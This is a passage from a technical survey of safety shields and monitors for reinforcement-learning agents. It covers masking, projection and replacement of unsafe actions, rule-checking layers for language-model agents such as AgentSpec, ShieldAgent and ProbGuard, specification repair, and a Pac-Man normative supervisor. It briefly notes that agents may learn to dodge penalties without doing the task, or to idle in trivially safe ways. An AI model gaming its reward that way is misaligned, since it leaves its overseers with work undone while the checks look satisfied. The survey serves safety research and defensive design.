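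4. While the agent is running, the system checks whether the current input lies in an unsafe box and consults the shield only if it does.

The merged boxes may contain some safe inputs, in which case the shield runs more often than necessary. But it always runs where the network might break a rule, so the system keeps the same guarantee it would have if the shield were always on.

Verification took about two hours per network, and the other preparatory steps took minutes. In Particle World, the shield was then active in 29–45% of steps, and the slowdown fell to a factor of 13–22. In a navigation task with lidar, the slowdown fell from a factor of 4.4–4.8 to 1.5–3.6. The researchers skipped the verifier for that task to save time, so the result is based on random tests and has only a probabilistic guarantee.

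The map of unsafe boxes is valid for only one network, so someone has to repeat the first three steps if the agent continues to learn. An ordinary shield depends only on the rules and the environment, so further learning doesn't invalidate it.

### Obstacles that appear during the run

Kim and colleagues' robot derives new constraints from its lidar at each step. A shield computed as a game, however, needs the obstacle positions in advance because it must account for all future steps. The 2025 paper by Corsi and colleagues, whose grid abstraction appeared in the water tank section, deals with obstacles that the robot detects along the way.

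A grid is feasible here because the robot's motion involves only three numbers, its two coordinates and its heading. The robot sees a square area around itself, which the coarsest grid divides into 400 cells by position. Any set of these cells may contain obstacles, so a designer who wanted to compute a shield in advance for every arrangement would have to compute 2⁴⁰⁰ shields.

Corsi and colleagues instead compute one shield for each cell, assuming that only that cell is blocked. When the robot sees a set of obstacles, the program takes the shields for the blocked cells and keeps only the actions that all of them permit. This can leave the robot without an action, for example if one shield permits only left turns and another only right turns. The program therefore runs the winning-region algorithm again to remove such dead ends and the states that could lead to them. This is faster than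 starting from the full model because the individual shields have already ruled out many transitions.

The robot must also stay safe when its view changes. The program treats everything outside the visible area as an obstacle, so each shield keeps the robot inside the area it could see when the shield was computed. At the next step, the program computes a new shield from the new view. If the robot's current position is not safe under the new shield, the program keeps using the old one until the position is safe under a later shield. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot then never collides and always has a permitted action, provided the obstacles do not move.

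The preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the grid. On 70 random navigation problems, the robot never collided, and updating the shield was up to five times faster than computing a new one. An update still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average. The robot's model has a time step of 0.1 seconds, so a real robot would often have to wait for the shield to update. The robot also sometimes got stuck, and the shield had no rule against loops.

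Compared with the lidar shield, this method tolerates disturbances, such as small random errors in the robot's motion, because each cell's list of successors can include them. However, it is limited to systems with few dimensions.

### Rule-checking layers for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling tools to run code, transfer money or operate websites. Nobody has an abstraction that covers everything a website or a computer might do next, so many safety layers for these agents do not use one. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a language for rules that consist of a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, before any money transfer, the program checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. The rules apply to the current state and the planned action, with no environment model or look-ahead. Such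 a layer could protect the water tank only if someone had worked out the two thresholds by hand. With hand-written rules, a household robot agent carried out none of the hazardous instructions in a benchmark; without them, it carried out up to 79% in some categories. The rules lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%, and evaluating a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model were less reliable. They caught 87% of risky programs and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the household agent, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but it also describes the first figure as the share of risky cases caught, which would make it the recall. One generated rule banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

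*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract LTL rules from policy documents. Before each action, the system retrieves the relevant rules, uses other models and tools to decide which of their statements are true, and checks the rules against the action and the history so far. It has no model of how the website will respond, so it cannot compute a winning region even though its rules are in temporal logic. Because some extracted rules are inaccurate, the system gives each rule a learned weight, and breaking a rule does not automatically block an action. In tests on agents under attack, it classified 90–92% of cases correctly, with false alarms in 4–6% of safe cases, and identified about 90% of the violated rules. Checking each case took 31–34 seconds. When the system gave feedback to a running web agent, the share of successfully completed tasks that complied with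 policy rose in all six environments, for example from 23% to 51% on the software platform GitLab. Even with this feedback, 20–49% of completed tasks broke a policy, depending on the environment.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025), a successor to AgentSpec, does look ahead. It records an agent's runs, reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts, and counts how often one combination of facts follows another. In the paper's kitchen example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 observed transitions from the state "in the kitchen, stove off", so that step gets a probability of 17%. From such counts, the monitor calculates the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if it falls below a threshold. For household agents, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. A stricter setting that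 halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with prompting. In driving tests, a threshold that caused no false alarms gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds before a violation. The model built from these counts is a Markov chain, which, unlike an MDP, has no separate actions. It predicts what this agent will probably do, not what would happen if the agent acted differently, so the monitor can raise an alarm but cannot compute which actions are safe.

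## What shields do to learning and task performance

The Snake agent that trained with a shield won fewer games once the shield was removed than an agent that trained without one. The shield changed what the agent learned as well as what it could do, because a model-free agent learns about its environment only from the actions it carries out, and the shield filters those actions.

A shield can help an agent reach rewards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) put an agent that moved at random into a maze of traps. Without a shield, it crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it could not crash, and it found the exit after about 47 steps. Reward in this maze comes mainly from reaching the exit, so an agent that keeps crashing rarely gets any.

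### Which actions the agent gets to try

A shield's effect on the agent's data depends on how the shield handles unsafe actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes replacement, projection and masking. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, projection swaps it for the closest safe one, and masking prevents the agent from choosing it. Masking is preemptive, while replacement and projection are post-posed.

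Suppose a robot can drive at any speed from 0 to 10, but only speeds up to 4 are safe. Its untrained policy picks all speeds with equal probability, so 60% of its proposals are unsafe.

| Treatment of an unsafe speed | Speeds the robot drives |
|---|---|
| Replacement by a random safe speed | evenly spread from 0 to 4 |
| Replacement by a stop | 0 in 60% of steps, otherwise evenly spread |
| Projection | 4 in 60% of steps, otherwise evenly spread |
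| Masking, by shrinking the range 0–10 to 0–4 | evenly spread from 0 to 4 |

With projection, most of the data come from the edge of the safe range, so the agent learns less about the speeds inside it. Random replacement and masking produce the same data at first but different data later in training. Once the policy has settled on an unsafe speed of 5, the robot with masking always drives at 2, while the robot with random replacement still drives at a random safe speed each time. Random replacement therefore encourages exploration, but until the agent learns to propose safe speeds, it has more difficulty using what it has learned.

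Masking is simpler when the list of actions is finite. The program sets the probabilities of the blocked actions to zero and scales up the rest. If a policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shield blocks the first, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4.

### Crediting an overridden action

A post-posed shield raises a question that masking avoids. Suppose the water tank holds 95 litres, the valve is closed, and the agent proposes to open it. The shield keeps the valve closed, and the heater's energy use gives a reward of −2. The agent can update the Q-value of "close" as usual, because the valve carried out that action. But it also has to decide what to learn about "open". Alshiekh and colleagues describe two rules:

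- **Penalise the rejected action.** The agent updates "open" with a negative reward that the designer has chosen. It can then learn to avoid the action without ever causing an overflow.
- **Pass on the reward.** The agent updates "open" with −2, the reward that closing the valve earned.

If the agent credits the reward to the action it proposed, the Q-values of "open" and "close" converge to the same value, because both proposals leave the valve closed. A policy that proposes "open" can therefore be optimal as long as the shield corrects it. Without the shield, the same policy could make the tank overflow.

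A penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid "open" only if it is large enough. With a penalty of −1, "open" still looks better than "close" at −2. Even a large penalty works only for actions the agent has tried, and a neural network may misestimate the value of an unsafe action in a state it has rarely seen. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore conclude that the final policy may contain unsafe actions under either rule, so the shield has to stay on after training.

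The same is true of a preemptive shield. If all Q-values start at zero, the Q-value of "open" at 95 litres stays at zero because the agent never tries the action. The Q-value of "close" becomes negative as the agent receives penalties for using energy. If someone then removed the shield, the agent would open the valve.

Post-posed shields can also speed up learning by letting the agent update several Q-values in one step. If the agent submits a ranked list of three actions and all three are unsafe, it can update the Q-values of those three and of the action the shield chose instead.

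### Does learning still converge?

Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield need not prevent a learning algorithm from converging. They treat the shield as part of the environment. Each state of the combined environment is a pair (s, g), where s is a state of the original MDP and g a state of the shield. When the agent proposes action a, the probability of moving to (s′, g′) is

P′((s, g), a, (s′, g′)) = Σ ρ(c | s, g, a) · P(s, c, s′).

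Here ρ(c | s, g, a) is the probability that the shield executes c when the agent proposes a, and the sum runs over the actions c that move the shield from g to g′. If a is safe, the shield always executes it. The result, called the product MDP, is an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on it.

The argument requires the agent to see the shield's state. Suppose the agent sees only that the tank holds 50 litres and the valve is open. The shield overrides "close" if the valve opened one second ago but permits it if the valve opened five seconds ago. The same action then has different effects in what looks to the agent like the same state, which violates the Markov property. The agent needs no extra information when the current MDP state already determines the shield's state, as it does for a rule such as "never enter the lava" when the agent sees its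 own position.

The shield must also choose replacement actions with probabilities that do not change over time, though they may depend on the current state and the agent's proposal. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a post-posed shield could pick the safe action with the highest Q-value, to disturb the agent's policy as little as possible. This shield does not meet the condition while the Q-values are still changing. A shield recomputed from new data during training does not meet it either, but the argument applies again once the shield stops changing.

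The agent converges to the best policy the shield permits, which may be worse than the best policy overall. In the lava gridworld, a worst-case shield blocks the slippery step, so Q-learning converges to the detour, with a return of 7.29 instead of 7.65. The convergence argument also doesn't cover algorithms that may fail to converge on ordinary MDPs, including many that use neural networks.

### The experiments of 2018

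Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four domains. In the first, a robot using tabular Q-learning had to visit coloured regions in a given order in two gridworlds. In the smaller, 9-by-9 gridworld, it also had to avoid walls and never stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Without a shield, the robot reached the maximum reward when the penalty for violations was moderate, but not when it was large. A robot that gave the shield three ranked actions also reached the maximum, and learned faster.

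In the larger gridworld, of 15 by 9 cells, the robot had to avoid colliding with another agent that circled the centre. Only the version that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the shortest route. Shielded versions that submitted one action, or that received penalties, settled on longer routes. The shield prevented violations in all these versions, so the crediting rule affected only performance.

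In the second domain, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block. It used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent controls a submarine that collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield enforced this rule and another that forbade surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. It prevented all violations of both but did not change the agent's score. The agent learned from screen images, while the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator, so the test did not include errors in recognising these values.

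In the last domain, a water tank, two closely related learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, found an optimal policy with and without the shield, but much sooner with it.

The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones in every domain, and usually learned faster. The conditions were favourable for shields, because the gridworld shields used exact models of their environments and all the tasks could be completed without breaking a rule.

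### Slippery ground and an adversary

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* gives newer evidence from the two gridworlds where reward training alone did poorly. Both experiments used preemptive shields and PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a neural-network policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. The results are averages over five training runs.

On the slippery ground, the agent had a 10% chance of sliding north or south, depending on the tilt of the tile. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for sliding into lava. The shield used a fixed risk threshold for each action, like the later version of the Snake shield.

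The experiment compared risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, which in effect set a minimum distance from the lava. An agent two consecutive slips away from the lava has a risk of about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and an agent three slips away has a risk of about 0.001. With either threshold, the agent earned a high reward early in training and had only a few accidents. Some accidents are expected because small permitted risks add up over many steps.

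In the other gridworld, the agent lost 0.01 per step and 1 when the adversary caught it. The shield had a threshold of zero and assumed that the adversary could move in the worst possible way, although the adversary followed a fixed patrol route. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. Even an overly pessimistic model helped with the task here, since the agent didn't have to learn to avoid capture by trial and error.

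Neither experiment used a post-posed shield, so neither measured the bias that, according to the paper, such a shield can introduce when it corrects actions.

### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three kinds of intervention on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used the same set of safe states for every shield and trained each configuration ten times with five learning algorithms. All the shielded agents stayed safe, but on the quadrotor the unshielded agents still violated the safety rules after their performance had levelled off.

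Replacing each unsafe action with a random safe one gave the highest average reward on the quadrotor and needed fewer interventions than projection. Masking worked well with a finite list of actions. For continuous actions, the version of masking tested requires the safe actions to form a box with the same centre as the full range, so it rules out many safe actions if the true safe set has a different shape.

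Projection also needed a fallback, because small numerical errors sometimes left the optimiser without a solution. Since projection moves an unsafe action only to the edge of the safe set, the agent may have few safe actions at the next step, and hardly any after several unsafe proposals in a row.

The same benchmark tested four ways of crediting an overridden action:

| Name in the paper | Action the agent updates | Reward it uses |
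|---|---|---|
| naive | proposed | reward received |
| adaption penalty | proposed | reward received, with a penalty |
| safe action | executed | reward received |
| both | proposed and executed | with the penalty for the proposed action, without it for the executed one |

The adaption penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. On average, agents trained with it outperformed unshielded ones. But in the larger gridworld of 2018, penalties led to longer routes, so the best crediting rule seems to depend on the task and the algorithm. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent might learn to avoid the penalty without doing the task.

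The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, the part of an algorithm that estimates returns, learn from the executed action and not only from the proposed one. The benchmark only partly supports this advice, since learning from executed actions helped with projection on the quadrotor but hurt with replacement. This approach also suits off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn from any action, better than on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the data come from the current policy.

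In the pendulum experiments, PPO with continuous actions averaged a reward of −1.14 after training on projected actions, and the shield corrected 76% of its proposals. After training on its own proposals, it averaged −0.06 and the shield made almost no corrections. TD3, an off-policy algorithm, averaged −0.07 either way.

### Why projection can stop learning

Projection's weakness is that it can map different unsafe actions to the same safe action, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. If the highest safe speed is 4, proposals of 5 and 9 both become 4 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell from the reward that 5 was closer to a safe speed than 9.

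The effect depends on where the designer puts the projection. The designer can treat it as part of the environment, as in the product MDP. The learning algorithm then stays the same, and the critic has to learn that all proposed speeds above 4 give the same return. Alternatively, the designer can make the projection the last layer of the policy network. The algorithm then calculates how a small change in the proposed speed a would change the executed speed, min(a, 4). This function is flat above 4, so its derivative is zero and the algorithm gets no signal to change the proposal. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that optimisation can then remain stuck indefinitely.

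When an action has several dimensions, only part of the learning signal disappears. A robot that proposes an unsafe speed along with a steering angle can still learn to steer better if the speed limit does not depend on the angle.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best returns are the same for both designs. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction helps, because a proposal of 9 is then penalized more than a proposal of 5. When both designs had such improvements, the one with the projection inside the policy matched or outperformed the other in a range of environments. However, it requires more computation, because the algorithm has to differentiate through the projection at every update.

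For robot arms, *X-Safe* (2026) presents a form of continuous masking as an alternative to projection to the boundary, which it describes as a frequent cause of instability in both training and use. The masking corrects an action along the direction of the policy's original action, so the arm still moves in that direction.

### Agents that cannot see the whole state

All these experiments assume that the shield has access to the state of the environment. Carr and colleagues study agents that receive only partial information, such as a robot that can detect whether it is on a trap but not exactly where it is. Their shield keeps a list of every state the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations. It permits an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, there will still be a way of acting that is safe for every state on the updated list.

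In the trap maze, a DQN agent without a shield estimated that moving south had the highest return, 784, compared with 733 for moving west. Moving south was a good choice from some of the positions the agent could have been in, but from its actual position the move led towards a trap, which the agent hit two steps later. A shield would have blocked the move if it made a crash unavoidable from any of the possible positions.

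The shield requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not of their probabilities. If the specification only forbids bad states, the model may include transitions that never occur, as in the tank's abstraction. One sentence in the paper reverses this condition, but the formal definition is correct. If the specification also requires the agent to be able to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions. Otherwise, the only route to the goal might depend on a transition that never occurs, and the shield would let the agent enter a state from which it cannot reach the goal.

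Carr and colleagues ran five learning algorithms on six gridworlds and computed each shield in less than three minutes. They also trained the REINFORCE algorithm behind a shield for 1,000 episodes and then removed the shield, either all at once or by gradually lowering the probability of applying it. The agent kept learning in both cases. The table shows the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six gridworlds.

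| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

An agent that loses its shield gradually can learn from occasional mistakes while the shield still prevents most of them. Its reward also stayed close to the fully shielded agent's. The Snake agent, by contrast, had no chance to adapt after losing its shield, which may explain why it did worse than an agent that had never had one. Gradual removal still led to five violations, so it is suitable only where a violation is tolerable. Carr and colleagues propose it for shields that are stricter than necessary.

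Another test used the trap maze to compare giving an agent the shield's information with blocking its actions. An unshielded agent received its observation, the list of possible positions and the list of actions a shield would permit. A shielded agent that received only the observation did far better. Evidently, telling the agent which actions were permitted helped less than blocking the others.

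The list of possible positions was still useful to a shielded agent. In the maze, shielded REINFORCE learned quickly with the list but needed roughly 2,000 episodes to perform well without it. When Carr and colleagues made the gridworlds fully observable, REINFORCE found the best policy quickly even without a shield, so in these tasks shields speed up learning mainly for agents with limited information.

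### When the shield prevents the agent from finishing its task

In a gridworld called Evade, where the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it, the shield hardly affected learning. An agent that moved at random reached the door about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one, so it still rarely received a reward. The shield seldom blocked anything, and when it did, the agent often had another action that was just as good. Many of the blocked actions were also very unlikely to cause a collision, so blocking them barely improved the average reward.

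Another gridworld, Refuel, shows that a shield can make performance worse. A rover has to cross a grid without running out of energy, and its movements are partly random. Whenever the rover could end up stranded, the shield sends it back to a charging station, so it may need many attempts before it happens to get far enough. In very short episodes, the shielded rover never reached the goal, while an unshielded rover risked running out of energy and often arrived in fewer than 13 steps. The shield's disadvantage faded as episodes became longer.

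The shield in Refuel is designed to keep the goal reachable, so it never lets the rover enter a dead end, but it doesn't make the rover go to the goal. Carr and colleagues prove that an agent reaches the goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying every permitted action, with no limit on how long this takes. A trained agent that always picks the action it rates highest does not keep trying every permitted action, so whether it reaches the goal depends on what it has learned.

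A specification that only forbids bad states offers even less protection against trivial behaviour. For example, a car that stands at the side of the road forever satisfies a rule against collisions. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly conservative model can lead to such behaviour, because the shield permits only actions that can be proved safe, and driving may not be one of them. They therefore recommend making the set of provably safe actions match the set of actually safe actions as closely as possible.

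### Repairing specifications so that progress stays possible

Georgescu and colleagues address the loss of progress in their repair method, which weakens a specification when the environment breaks one of its assumptions. Their specifications can include goals that the agent must reach repeatedly. In the mine, high water must always be cleared eventually. The shield blocks any action that would let the environment prevent this forever.

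Adding this goal exposed a gap in the specification. The pump must stay off while there is methane, so if methane never disappeared, the pump could never clear the water and no shield would exist. Georgescu and colleagues therefore added the assumption that, again and again, the mine is free of methane for two consecutive steps. Two steps are enough because, in the model, the water is no longer high after two steps of pumping. The designer of an ordinary shield might never notice that its guarantee depends on such an assumption.

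The DQN agents trained in a mine where methane and high water never occurred together and were tested in one where they sometimes did. "Compliance" in the table means the controller obeyed the repaired rules, which require pumping only when there is no methane.

| Controller | Compliance in training | Compliance in the test | Reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
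| DQN with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| DQN with a repaired shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |

The fixed shield let all actions through whenever its rules contradicted each other, so it failed in the test. The repaired shield stayed compliant at almost the same reward and replaced 19% of the agent's actions, compared with 40% for the fixed shield. Compliance lowered the agent's reward compared with the unshielded agent, but by far less than having a fixed controller make all the decisions.

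The second test used Seaquest again, with PPO agents. The original specification assumed that the submarine used one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test, consumption doubled once the oxygen fell to a certain level. The submarine also had to reach the depth of every diver who appeared, which was no longer always possible. The repair program kept the oxygen rule and dropped only the obligations that had become impossible.

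| Agent | Score in training | Score in the test | Oxygen rule obeyed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 142 | 0 | 0% |
| Hand-written shield | 377 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Shield from the original specification | 224 | 0 | 0% |
| Shield from the corrected specification | 262 | 76 | 100% |
| Shield repaired during the run | 225 | 59 | 100% |

All four shields enforced the oxygen rule in training, but the hand-written one gave the highest score under normal conditions. After the change, the formal shields were no safer than the hand-written one unless their model was correct. Repairing the shield during the run worked about as well as knowing the new oxygen consumption in advance, since the difference between the last two rows is within the variation across the five training runs.

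Two other algorithms used no shield and learned to keep the frequency of violations below a limit. In Seaquest, they obeyed the oxygen rule in both training and the test but scored only about 20 points. In the mine, they complied during training but almost never during the test.

The repair method works only with a finite description of the environment. The program may also have to alternate many times between proposing a weaker specification and checking whether a shield exists for it. This can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent, and the agent has to wait until the new shield is ready.

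## Pac-Man forbidden to eat ghosts: a theorem prover as supervisor

Changing a rule means computing a new shield, and the agent may have to wait for it. A normative supervisor keeps the norms in a separate norm base and works out at every step which of them apply. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues attached such a supervisor to a trained Pac-Man agent in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). The supervisor represents its norms as rules in defeasible deontic logic. The same team tested more norms in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022).

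The maze is 20 by 11 cells, with 97 food pellets, two power pellets, and a blue and an orange ghost that move at random. The points for food, steps, winning and losing are the same as in the probabilistic-shield experiment. For a while after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts are "scared", and he can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids eating either ghost.

Pac-Man can eat each ghost at most twice and a game takes at least 100 steps, so the maximum score is 970 (food) + 500 (winning) + 800 (ghosts) − 100 (steps) = 2,170. Without eating ghosts, it is 1,370. The norm therefore forbids something the game rewards, whereas the rules in most of the earlier examples only kept the agent away from things that also ended its run or lowered its score.

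### One move through the supervisor

Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor at cell (2, 3) and a scared ghost is two cells north of him, at (2, 5). He can move north, move south or stop.

1. The agent sends the supervisor the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the list of possible actions. A translator turns this information into facts such as *pacman(2,3)*, *ghost(2,5)* and *scared(ghost)*. It leaves out the food, which no norm mentions.
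2. A second translator adds the norm "do not eat ghosts" and the constitutive norms for the current position. One of them says that the ghost is in Pac-Man's north range, because it is within one cell of (2, 4), the cell he would enter. Another says that moving north counts as eating the ghost if a scared ghost is in that range.
3. SPINdle, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, derives that moving north is forbidden.
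4. The supervisor removes "north" from the list and returns "south" and "stop".
5. The policy picks whichever of these has the higher Q-value. If the Q-values are 210 for north, 140 for south and 135 for stop, Pac-Man moves south.

The supervisor thus works like a preemptive shield. The constitutive norm in the second step is essential, because without it the prover would know that eating ghosts is forbidden but not that moving north has anything to do with eating. In the logic, the norm becomes a rule that passes the prohibition down to the action:

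scared(ghost), inNorthRange(ghost), O(¬eat) ⇒ O(¬north)

The rule is deliberately cautious. The supervisor treats any move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost as eating one, even though the ghost might have moved away.

The translator writes range rules only for the current positions, which keeps the prover's task small. In the 2022 tests of the vegan norm, SPINdle rarely handled more than 50 rules and took 1.1 milliseconds on average.

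### How the prover reaches a conclusion

A rule is applicable if all its conditions hold and discarded if one of them does not. The arrow → marks a strict rule, ⇒ a defeasible one and ⇝ a defeater. Neufeld and colleagues take their definition of provability from earlier work by Governatori and others. The obligation O(p) is defeasibly provable if

1. some strict or defeasible rule for O(p) is applicable, and
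2. every rule for the opposite, O(¬p), is either discarded or weaker than some applicable rule for O(p).

If the opposing rule is a defeater, the stronger rule in the second condition must be strict or defeasible. The definition resembles a debate in which one side presents an argument and must then rebut every counterargument the other side presents.

The 2022 article illustrates the definition with an abstract prohibition and its exception. A red light and an ambulance make the example concrete:

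- r₀: red ⇒ O(¬pass). When the light is red, do not pass.
- r₁: siren ⇝ O(pass). An ambulance with its siren on may pass.

If the light is red and there is no siren, r₀ is applicable and r₁ is discarded, so the prohibition is provable. If the siren is on, r₁ is applicable too. Because r₀ is not stronger than r₁, the second condition fails and the prohibition is no longer provable. Passing is not obligatory either, because r₁ is a defeater and the first condition requires a strict or defeasible rule.

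To require the ambulance to pass, the designer would replace r₁ with a defeasible rule, r₂: siren ⇒ O(pass), and add the priority r₂ > r₀.

| Rules | Siren | Result at a red light |
|---|---|---|
| r₀, r₁ | off | passing is forbidden |
| r₀, r₁ | on | passing is permitted but not required |
| r₀, r₂, no priority | on | neither obligation is provable |
| r₀, r₂, with r₂ > r₀ | on | passing is obligatory |

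In the third row, each rule blocks the other. If r₀ were strict, passing would remain forbidden even for the ambulance in the second row. Neufeld and colleagues therefore write the vegan norm as a defeasible rule so that they can add exceptions later, although it has none at first.

### When every action breaks a norm

Sometimes the prover forbids every possible action. The supervisor then looks for the "lesser evil" by testing the actions one at a time. It adds the fact O(a) to the theory, as if action a were obligatory, and runs SPINdle again. This fact defeats the rules that forbid a. The supervisor then reads SPINdle's log and computes

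score(a) = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated.

The supervisor returns the actions with the highest score, and if several are tied, the policy chooses among them. The search took 45.6 milliseconds on average in the 2022 tests because SPINdle has to run once for every action.

One of these tests adds a contrary-to-duty obligation modelled on the gentle murder puzzle: if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must do so while standing still. In a position taken from an earlier game, one scared ghost is directly east of him and another is around a corner to the northwest. He can move west, move east or stop, and each counts as eating a ghost. Under the vegan norm alone, the three actions have the same score. With the added obligation, moving west or east violates two norms and stopping violates one, so the supervisor returns only "stop".

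The obligation to stand still never permits Pac-Man to eat a ghost, because the supervisor uses the score only when no compliant action exists.

### Does counting norms rank wrongs sensibly?

The score was inspired by a principle from the Mīmāṃsā school of Indian philosophy. In the seventh century, Kumārila used this principle to resolve conflicts among the commands of the Vedas by preferring the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. Counting conflicts works well enough for Pac-Man, which has few norms, all of similar weight.

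The score works badly when norms differ in importance. Suppose a self-driving car can avoid hitting a cyclist only by crossing a solid line and driving onto the pavement. Hitting the cyclist breaks one norm and swerving breaks two, so if the options are otherwise equal, the car hits the cyclist. The score also gives credit for norms the action complies with, so fulfilling several trivial duties can offset a serious violation.

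The designer can give a norm more weight by writing it more than once. Neufeld tested this in an "unfair vegan" version of the game, with a second rule against eating the blue ghost. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate an average of 0.002 blue and 0.034 orange ghosts per game, compared with 0.023 and 0.020 under the ordinary vegan norm. The duplicate rule worked as intended, but it also means the ranking depends on how the norms are written. A prohibition that a law spreads over three clauses would count three times. If the designer of the car writes "do not hit cyclists" three times, the supervisor will still choose hitting the cyclist, which counts as three violations, over an option that breaks four minor rules.

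Neufeld acknowledges that there is no general proof that the highest-scoring action has the fewest violations. The dissertation therefore presents a second version of the supervisor, which assumes that the agent has performed an action and counts the obligations left unfulfilled. This version provably minimises the number of violations, and copying a rule no longer changes the result. But it still counts all violations equally, whether a murder or a parking offence.

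Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, instead give each norm a weight and a priority level. They use answer set programming, in which a solver searches for consistent sets of conclusions. The solver first minimises the total weight of violations at the highest level, then at the next, and so on. In one of their examples, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but a child needs to go to hospital. Helping the child is at level 3 and the dinner is at level 2, so no number of dinner promises could outweigh helping the child. Within a level, several small obligations can together match a large one. The researchers also used their method to filter Pac-Man's actions and report performance comparable to the supervisor's, with ethically preferable results.

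Strict priorities can also rank options badly. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that in some environments every course of action carries some risk of violating the most important norm. An agent that learns under a strict order may then ignore its task and all its other norms to reduce that risk very slightly. They prefer an order in which a large improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a small loss on a higher one, although someone still has to decide what counts as large and small.

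### The six tests of 2021

Neufeld and colleagues trained two policies without any norms. The "safe" policy did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones and learned to avoid both, while the "hungry" policy did and learned to eat the scared ones. The tests covered the vegan norm and a "vegetarian" norm, which protects only the blue ghost. Each test consisted of 100 games.

| Norms | Policy | Games won | Average score | Highest score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
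|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | safe | 88% | 1,189.4 | 1,526 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| none | hungry | 87% | 1,503.5 | 2,133 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| vegan | safe | 89% | 1,193.4 | 1,526 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| vegan | hungry | 92% | 1,211.7 | 1,350 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| vegetarian | hungry | 94% | 1,413.8 | 1,742 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| vegetarian, with "danger" norm | hungry | 87% | 1,336.2 | 1,747 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Under the vegan norm, the hungry policy ate no ghosts, and its average score fell by 292 points. That is less than the 340 points it had got per game from eating 1.7 ghosts on average. It scored a larger share of the available points with the norm, 88% of 1,370 compared with 69% of 2,170 without it. It also won five more games in 100, but that difference could easily be chance.

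The safe policy is a weaker test of the supervisor because it rarely ate ghosts even without supervision. Its total fell from five ghosts to three in 100 games, too small a change to credit to the supervisor.

The hungry policy's perfect record did not hold in 2022, when the researchers trained the agent for 250 games instead of 100 and tested it on 1,000. The agent ate 1.74 ghosts per game without norms and 0.043 per game (43 in total) under the vegan norm. The supervisor thus prevented almost 98% of violations, and the agent won nearly as many games (90.7%, compared with 90.9% without norms).

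### Learning the norm from examples

The idea of a Pac-Man who must not eat ghosts comes from Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*. A short version appeared the following year as *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019). Their agent receives no explicit norm and has to infer it from examples of good behaviour:

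1. The researchers collect 100 demonstration games in which Pac-Man avoids eating ghosts.
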